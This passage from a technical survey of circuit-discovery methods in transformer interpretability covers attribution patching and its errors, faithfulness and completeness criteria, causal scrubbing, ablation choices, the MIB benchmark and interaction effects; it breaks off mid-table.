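Attribution patching, which Kramár and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda, replaces all these runs with an estimate. Let M(a) be the measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the input as in the clean run. If the corrupted activation is a + δ, the exact effect of noising the component is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

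A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + …,

where the gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the measure changes with each coordinate of a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves

Δ ≈ δ · ∇M(a).

For example, if a patch changes two coordinates by −1 and 2, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1), the estimated effect is (−1)(0.5) + (2)(−0.1) = −0.7. One backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradient for every component. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the effect of patching each component in the model on one pair of prompts.

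Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. A receiver's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so corrupting the edge from u to v changes v's input by z′(u) − z(u), the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs. The estimate is

(z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇ᵥM,

where ∇ᵥM is the gradient with respect to the input of v. For the edge from 8.6 to 9.9, this is the change in the output of 8.6 times the gradient at the query input of 9.9. The same three passes cover all 32,491 edges. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

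Edge attribution patching recovered the known edges better than ACDC did on two of three tasks with published circuits, even though its estimates for individual edges were not very good. When Syed and colleagues compared these estimates with exact patching on a task of completing Python documentation in a small model, they found an R² of only 0.27. A method can evidently rank many edges usefully while getting the size of their effects wrong. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that circuits found by people are an imperfect standard.

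Gradient-based estimates of patching effects can use the logit difference but not the KL divergence, which is ACDC's default metric. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every estimate would be zero.

### When the linear estimate fails

Attention weights are a common source of error because they saturate. If only one key or query changes and a head chooses between two positions, the attention weight on one of them is the sigmoid function

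σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)),

where a is the difference between their scores. Suppose a is 6 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the true effect is −0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, and the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02. The patch moves nearly all of the head's attention elsewhere, and the estimate is close to zero.

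Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. With five points (−0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6), the average slope in the example is 0.097 and the estimate is −0.78. Hanna and colleagues added this to edge attribution patching, but they blend the token embeddings of the two prompts and run the model on each blend. Five steps were enough in practice.

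They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small by measuring how much of the model's performance each circuit retained when all other edges were corrupted. The integrated version matched or beat the plain one throughout. On subject–verb agreement, the plain version's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. But on IOI, as edges were added, circuits from exact patching soon retained more than 80% of the logit difference, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%.

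Kramár and colleagues found that components can also be missed when their effects cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is 1.0 and its effect through later layers is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by a tenth, at −0.99, the estimated total shrinks to 0.01. To address this, they compute the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and average the absolute values. For saturated attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly after the patch and use the gradient only from there on, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The cancellation fix needs a backward pass for every layer, but averaging over many prompts reduces the need for it because the effects rarely cancel on all of them.

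In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (June 2026), Zhang and Wang argued that the main source of error lies further downstream. The largest term that the linear estimate omits is ½ δᵀHδ, and H depends on the whole network after the patched component. They found that this network-wide curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the activation function at the patched neuron, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on this local curvature gave errors above 750%. This is good evidence against local fixes for MLP neurons, but weaker evidence against the attention fix of Kramár and colleagues, which Zhang and Wang did not include in their comparison.

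The paper's own correction adds the missing term using one more backward pass per component, without needing the full matrix H. For large patches, the method splits the change into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Linear estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
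|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

A one-step correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M. The sigmoid example shows why a single step can be inaccurate over a long distance. One step changes the estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10, whereas five steps give −0.92, close to the true −0.88. On factual recall, even five steps removed only a modest part of the error. The main experiments cover heads, neurons and MLP outputs, not edges, so it is unclear how much the correction would improve estimates for edges.

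Zhang and Wang also flag estimates that may be wrong, using the ratio of the missing term's size to the linear estimate's size. In the sigmoid example this ratio is about 4. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. By their count, the correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt, while an exact patch takes one forward pass. For a short list of heads, it therefore seems simpler to measure the effect directly.

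### Edges at token positions

Most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions, then keep or discard the edge at all of them. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors this causes. An edge that scores 5 at one position and −5 at another totals zero and is discarded, although it matters at both. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions also outranks one that scores 8 at the single position where the computation happens.

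Both errors are common enough to change a circuit. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with and without cancellation across positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. Repeating one method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9% of them. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Position-aware circuit discovery scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds edges between positions, which the usual graph leaves out. For example, in IOI, an S-inhibition head at the final "to" reads its value from the second "John". To score that connection, the method recomputes the head's output at "to" with only the value at "John" corrupted, and multiplies the change by the gradient at the head's output. It scores connections through keys and queries the same way. This makes the graph much larger, with about 455,000 edges within positions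 alone for the 14-token example sentence, but the resulting circuits are smaller. On Greater-Than, they matched the full model's answers about as often as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Prompts of different lengths complicate this, because the fifth token of one may not correspond to the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as good as those from labels written by people. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, which rules out mixing sentences with different structures.

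### Screening by gradient and confirming by patching

The usual approach is to score all components or edges with gradients, then run exact patching on those with the highest scores. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with the largest estimated effects and working down. Syed and colleagues suggest running edge attribution patching first, then ACDC on the edges that remain. This combination recovered the documentation circuit better than the gradient scores alone.

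Exact patching removes false positives from a shortlist made by attribution patching, but it never tests components that were left off because their attribution scores were near zero. For example, Zhang and Wang found that head 4.11, one of the two previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, ranked seventh among GPT-2 small's heads by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A shortlist of the top 20 heads by attribution score would have left it out.

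Kramár and colleagues partly guard against missed components by patching random subsets of components and comparing the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that do not. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among components left off the shortlist. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead improve the gradient estimates. They observed that a few components account for most of the error and that a component's error is similar across prompts of the same task, so they patch a small set exactly and add a learned correction to the estimate for each of the others.

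Even exact patching can misrank components if it tests them separately. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) used ordinary noising to score the IOI circuit's name-mover heads at 0.14 and their backups at 0.74, because the backups compensate when the name-mover heads are corrupted. When they also held later components at their clean values to prevent this compensation, the name-mover heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A perfect gradient estimate of ordinary noising would have reproduced the misleading ranking.

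## Testing the whole circuit

Components that matter individually may not be enough to produce the behaviour together, so researchers usually test a finished circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference, and let F(C) be the average when only the circuit C is left running. A circuit is faithful if

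|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads this gap was 0.46. F(M) was 3.56, so F(C) was 3.10, and the circuit kept 3.10 / 3.56 = 87% of the model's performance.

This ratio is awkward if the ablated model has a preference of its own. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* therefore uses the same normalisation as for a denoising patch, with the empty circuit ∅ (the model with everything ablated) in place of the corrupted run:

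f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m is the logit difference. If m is 3.0 for the full model and −3.0 for the empty circuit, a circuit with a logit difference of 4.2 scores (4.2 + 3.0) / 6.0 = 1.2, or 120%.

A score above 100% usually means that the circuit leaves out components that suppress the behaviour, such as the negative name-mover heads in IOI, so it isn't better than a score of 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports an extreme case, a circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 3.48 on one type of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening invites a wrong reading). As the researchers added features to their circuits, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

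A circuit can also score close to 100% and still be missing half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, whose results it combines with an OR. Either one alone reproduces the behaviour, so C₁ is perfectly faithful even though the model uses both. Their second criterion, completeness, requires

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small for every subset K of the circuit, where ∖K means "with K knocked out as well". In other words, the circuit and the model should react alike to the same damage. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still has C₂ and performs normally. The gap is large, so C₁ is incomplete.

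Minimality excludes unnecessary parts. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components in the circuit for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The choice of K matters because of redundancy. If the circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing. After C₂ is gone, removing the same component destroys the behaviour, so it does belong in the circuit.

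A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the incompleteness scores were small. They then built K greedily, choosing heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. By their own definition, the circuit is incomplete. The sets that produced these gaps mixed heads from several classes, and they could not explain them. Every head passed the minimality test, although the weakest accounted for only about 1% of the original logit difference.

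They also tested a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative name-mover heads, among others. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but knocking out random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

### Causal scrubbing

These criteria concern which components belong to a circuit. A circuit hypothesis usually also describes what each component computes, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a method for testing both at once. If a component represents only a particular property of the input, its activations on any two inputs that share the property should be interchangeable.

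As an example, a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, node B represents the same for the second, and node D combines A and B with an OR. Node C also feeds into D but is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

1. Write the hypothesis as a second graph, and match each of its nodes to a node in the network.
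2. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".
3. Work backwards from the output. For D, draw any input with the same answer to the OR, such as (8, 0, 4).
4. For A and B, draw separate inputs that agree with (8, 0, 4) on the relevant comparison. A needs a first number greater than 3, so (9, 1, 2) will do. B needs a second number that is not greater than 3, so (1, 2, 9) will do. C gets a random input.
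5. Continue inside A and B. Only the first number should matter to A, so A's other two numbers come from a random input. Do the same for B with everything except the second number.
6. Compute the network's output from this patchwork, and calculate the loss against the right answer for the reference input. Repeat with many reference inputs and average.

Here A sees a 9 and B sees a 2, so the network should still answer "yes". If the loss rises, some inputs that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable were not. Redwood Research reports the share of performance recovered,

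(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_model is the original loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps and L_shuffled is the loss with the labels randomly permuted.

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The basic hypothesis named three heads and what each one checks. The hypothesis recovered 88% of performance when it also explained how two of the heads do their check, 84% when it instead explained how the third does, and 72% when it explained all three. A single run testing the last version could combine activations from as many as 51 different inputs. For induction in a two-layer language model, the standard account recovered only 35%. Redwood Research's revised account recovered 86%, mainly because it let the induction heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one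 and allowed more routes through the first layer.

A failed test is fairly informative, although testing can penalize a roughly correct hypothesis too heavily. If a component represents a continuous quantity, the method swaps only inputs for which that quantity is exactly equal, and the dataset may contain few such pairs.

Passing the test establishes less, partly because a vague hypothesis allows few swaps. The hypothesis that the whole network computes the answer allows none, so it scores 100%. A score therefore means little unless we know how specific the hypothesis is. The method also cannot distinguish features that always occur together in the data. If all the long sentences in a dataset have plural subjects and all the short ones have singular subjects, the hypothesis that a component detects plurals will pass even if the component detects length. Redwood Research describes two other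 ways a wrong or incomplete hypothesis can look good. The hypothesis may leave out components that oppose the behaviour, which is also how faithfulness scores can exceed 100%. Or it may treat two correlated activations as independent, and swapping them separately can cancel noise that was hurting the model's performance. Redwood suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific wherever that changes the result most.

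The method did not catch on widely. One of its authors later commented on the post that the metric was still the most reasonable one available, and that its negative results were part of why the team gave up interpretability research. An author also admitted being confused about how to interpret the numbers. According to another comment, explanations of some toy models, such as one for modular arithmetic, had held up quite well.

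### Hypothesis tests for six circuits

Neither Wang and colleagues' criteria nor causal scrubbing includes a threshold for success. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) addressed this with statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They describe an ideal circuit as one that preserves the model's performance, contains everything the task needs, and has no redundant edges. They wrote one null hypothesis for each property.

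| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the probability that the circuit outperforms the full model is within 0.1 of one half |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full model's scores |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, at least 90% of the time |

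In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property being tested, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject the null. For minimality, a circuit passes only if the null is not rejected for any edge, after correcting for the number of edges tested. Nobody knows in advance which edges are irrelevant, so Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the newly added edges, and use the resulting change as the comparison.

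The tests covered six circuits. Two are in Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training, so the true circuit is known. One reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. Researchers had discovered the other four circuits in trained models: an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer, a circuit for completing Python documentation in a four-layer one, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small.

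| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the documentation circuit passed the minimality test. The main results list it as passing, but according to the appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges were significant.

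None of the four discovered circuits came close to equivalence. The IOI circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of prompts, the documentation circuit on 10%, Greater-Than on 7% and induction on 3%. The test is severe, however, because it counts how often a circuit falls short, not by how much. A circuit that was 1% worse than the model on every prompt would fail completely. Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a test with little statistical power rarely rejects anything, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

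Shi and colleagues also ran less strict tests, comparing each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two outperformed random circuits with 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But a circuit can do well on these tests and still contain unnecessary edges. The researchers could delete about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

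In the removal test, ablating all of GPT-2 small with values from corrupted prompts did less damage on IOI and Greater-Than than ablating just the circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate it.

### How the score depends on the ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored three published circuits in several ways.

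For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues first switched from ablating nodes to ablating edges. Node ablation leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, while edge ablation keeps only the connections included in the hypothesis. Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores, even though it removes more. When they also respected the token positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. This overshoot is worrying because this version is the closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.

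Makou and colleagues found the opposite pattern for edges in their circuits for a copying task. Keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's nodes, instead of only the edges the search had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. There is evidently no simple way to convert one kind of score into the other. A circuit that consists of edges should be tested with edge ablation, as Miller and colleagues recommend.

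The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first, as Wang and colleagues did to get their 87%, gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues also got much higher scores with the second method. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

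This spread across prompts is partly a property of the measure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that scores fluctuate greatly even when researchers find a separate circuit of the same size for each prompt, so that no circuit has to compromise between prompts. It finds that poor scores usually come from how the measure interacts with the distribution of edge scores, and seldom from missing important edges. A lower score on one prompt therefore does not show that its circuit recovers less of the model's behaviour. Miller and colleagues interpret the spread more harshly, concluding that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

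The largest change was in a circuit for recalling facts about sport. Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of" with football, basketball or baseball. The circuit's accuracy was far higher when Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the rest of the model than when they resample-ablated it, which reduced accuracy to 0%. This is below the 33% expected from random guessing because the donor prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so resampling adds evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. Resample-ablating the whole model also gave 0%.

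Miller and colleagues themselves point out that the researchers who proposed the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every component the task needs. A score of 0% does not refute a claim about location, but it does show that the listed edges cannot outweigh a competing answer carried by the rest of the model, so it would be wrong to call them a complete circuit.

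Different ablations remove different information, so the correct circuit can depend on which ablation is used. In the Tracr model that computes the proportion of x's, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation leaves it intact, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. Conmy and colleagues reported poor results for ACDC on the two Tracr models when it used corrupted activations, because they compared its output with the circuits that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues compared it with the circuits that resample ablation requires, ACDC recovered both perfectly.

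The same applies to IOI. Zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If the question is only which name the model chooses, mean ablation over sentences with other names is better.

The choice of prompts can matter just as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested IOI circuits in GPT-2 on variants of the task, keeping the 5% of edges with the highest attribution-patching scores. A circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on two-person prompts and −0.62 on three-person prompts. A circuit found on prompts with filler text scored 0.33 on the two-person prompts. When a circuit barely works on the prompts it came from, its failure on other prompts is stronger evidence about the search method than about whether the model uses a different mechanism there.

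### Different circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that scores well, with a sensible ablation and on the right prompts, may still not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on toy tasks small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. They found several circuits that replicated a network's behaviour with zero error. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations of what its parts compute, and several algorithms passed interchange tests perfectly.

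*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with a small example. The input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. If ablation sets a node to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output exactly. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B} and excludes {A, B}, the only one that describes the whole network.

Interventions on single nodes do show which circuit matches the network. Setting A to 0 when X is 1 leaves the network's output at 1, because B is still 1, but changes the output of the circuit {A} to 0. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the network's output to 1, but has no effect on the circuit {B}, which does not contain A. Only {A, B} responds as the network does. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion also compares the circuit with the model after further ablations.

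In real models, the circuit that a search returns also depends on which prompts the researcher happened to use. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. It separates the variation caused by resampling the dataset from the variation caused by changing the corrupted inputs or the settings of the search. To compare the edge sets E₁ and E₂ of two circuits, it uses the Jaccard index,

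|E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|.

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, the index is 60 / 140 = 0.43. The index measures only structural overlap, so the study also measures how well each circuit recovers the model's behaviour.

The distinction matters because circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. In June 2026, Makou and colleagues tested this on their copying task, in which the model reads a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced the 75 circuits.

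The differences between the bands' circuits may not reflect specialisation. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and each band had edges of its own, but adding one band's edges also improved performance on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits, with no apparent difference in what they computed. Makou and colleagues suggest that the search finds one of a set of equivalent subgraphs, and that small changes in the data affect which one it finds.

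Finding no difference could mean that the tests were not sensitive enough, so the researchers added a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the original test procedure detected this difference. This makes the main result fairly convincing. However, on the copying task, the tests could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also did not look for specialisation by token position or by features inside a component. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern.

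*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analytic choices, using the software library that Miller and colleagues had released, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This result and that of Makou and colleagues can both be true, because Makou and colleagues varied the data and kept the method fixed. If the ablation partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, circuits found with different methods may well do different things. Together, the results suggest that different edges are weak evidence of different mechanisms unless researchers also test each circuit on the other's inputs with one fixed method.

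*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests whether circuits of individual MLP neurons in real language models are unique. Alternative sets of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Non-uniqueness therefore also occurs outside toy networks, although its extent varies from prompt to prompt.

For work on a single behaviour, Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This gives a more stable circuit, but not necessarily a unique one.

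### The MIB benchmark

Scores depend heavily on the set-up, so search methods need to be compared under the same one. The circuit track of MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, standardises the set-up for IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school-level science questions. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and includes a model-task pair only if the model is at least 75% accurate on the task.

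A method has to supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or a score for every edge from which the organisers can build them. Everything outside a circuit takes its value from the fixed counterfactual prompt. If C(k) is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, and f is the normalised faithfulness defined earlier, the two measures are

CPR = ∫ f(C(k)) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C(k))| dk,

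with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is better when closer to 0. Suppose faithfulness is 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half. CPR is then 1.0, the same as for a method whose circuits match the model at every size, while CMD is 0.5. CMD is the better guide to whether a circuit explains the model, because CPR rewards circuits for leaving out components that oppose the right answer.

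*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in the 2025 competition on MIB. Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, since these edges help on some samples and hurt on others. The table compares their best-known entries with edge attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients, on the hidden test set.

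| Method | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, IOI, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | not given |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| With integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 |
| Mondorf and colleagues (hybrid) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 |

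On IOI, CMD can improve little further, and the entries are hard to tell apart. Methods differ more on harder tasks, but the newer ones don't always do better. On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, for example, the entry by Nikankin and colleagues had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. The organisers found no clear winner, and many entries covered only some of the models and tasks.

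The hybrid method's two scores for GPT-2 small must come from different circuits. If faithfulness averages 2.43 over all sizes, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43, but the reported CMD, which measures that distance, is 0.03. Presumably one set of circuits favours helpful edges and the other also keeps harmful ones. A method that scores well on both measures has therefore not found a single circuit that does well on both.

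Results from 2026 mostly emphasise CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP on Llama-3.1. RelP computes attributions through a modified copy of the model. It had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second best on the other two, compared with the results Mueller and colleagues originally published. Whether the modified copy works the same way as the original model is a separate question from whether the circuit is faithful.

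In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their search method with another, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. Their reported totals give an average CMD of about 0.24 for their method and 0.92 for MAttr. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2025 competition, because the circuits consist of whole heads and MLPs instead of edges and neither method was tuned for the benchmark. Their method also scores groups of heads together, because the effects of single heads do not simply add up.

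## Interactions that patching one component at a time can miss

Patching one component measures its effect while the rest of the model is in a particular state, and the effect may be different in another state. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374 logits, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects, so ablating each MLP had a larger effect when the other was already ablated.

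Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, report another such interaction in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Removing two rows of its weights together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each row alone. Patching activations one component at a time could miss such a pair, just as removing one row at a time could.

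### What noising and denoising measure

Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyse the problem using causal mediation analysis. Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the component's values on them. Y(a) is the output on the clean input, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on the clean input with the component's corrupted value patched in. Noising measures the natural indirect effect,

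NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

and denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

Both compare the component's clean value with its corrupted value. The rest of the model receives the clean input in the NIE and the corrupted input in the PIE. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction effect,

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

so NIE = PIE + INT. The table works this out for component A in the AND and OR circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda.

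| Quantity | In words | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Output of the clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | Clean run with A corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | Corrupted run with A restored | 0 | 1 |
| Y(a′) | Output of the corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| NIE | Effect of A when B is clean | 1 | 0 |
| PIE | Effect of A when B is corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| INT | NIE − PIE | +1 | −1 |

In the AND circuit, A affects the output only when B is also clean, so A's noising effect comes entirely from its interaction with B. In the OR circuit, a clean B makes A redundant, so the negative interaction exactly cancels A's pure effect and noising A alone does not change the output.

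Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give medical examples of the same distinction. Acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. In their simplified account, inflammation therefore has no effect on cancer without reflux, so the effect through inflammation is entirely an interaction between the two. By contrast, radiation that damages the gonads can cause infertility even after the exposure ends, so the effect through that damage is a pure indirect effect. They argue that interaction is informative about the underlying process and shouldn't be treated as a statistical nuisance.

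The names can mislead people who read across fields. What Judea Pearl called the natural indirect effect (NIE) in 2001 is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* follows Pearl's usage in its example of a drug that activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack a disease. It gives the indirect effect as zero, because the activated protein does nothing without the drug. Under the definitions above, the NIE would be the drug's entire effect. Papers on patching would be safer stating the formula, or just writing "noising" and "denoising".

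### Why interactions arise and when they vanish

A patch changes one component's contribution to the residual stream and leaves the other contributions in place. The skip connection carries the outputs of earlier layers around the component, and other heads in the same layer add their outputs. Later layers take the sum as input, and if they process it nonlinearly, the effect of changing one contribution can depend on the others.

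Suppose the component and everything that bypasses it each contribute 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and that later layers square the sum. The output is 4 when both are clean, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, so INT = 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If later layers doubled the sum instead, the outputs would be 4, 2, 2 and 0, so INT would be 0.

For smooth models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

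INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the later computation, averaged over the states between the four runs. In the squaring example this is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The interaction vanishes if the component or its bypass does not change, or if the later computation just adds their separate effects, as any linear function does.

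Noising and denoising should therefore agree best when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all of a model's heads by noising effect and by denoising effect, then correlating the two rankings.

| Model | Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
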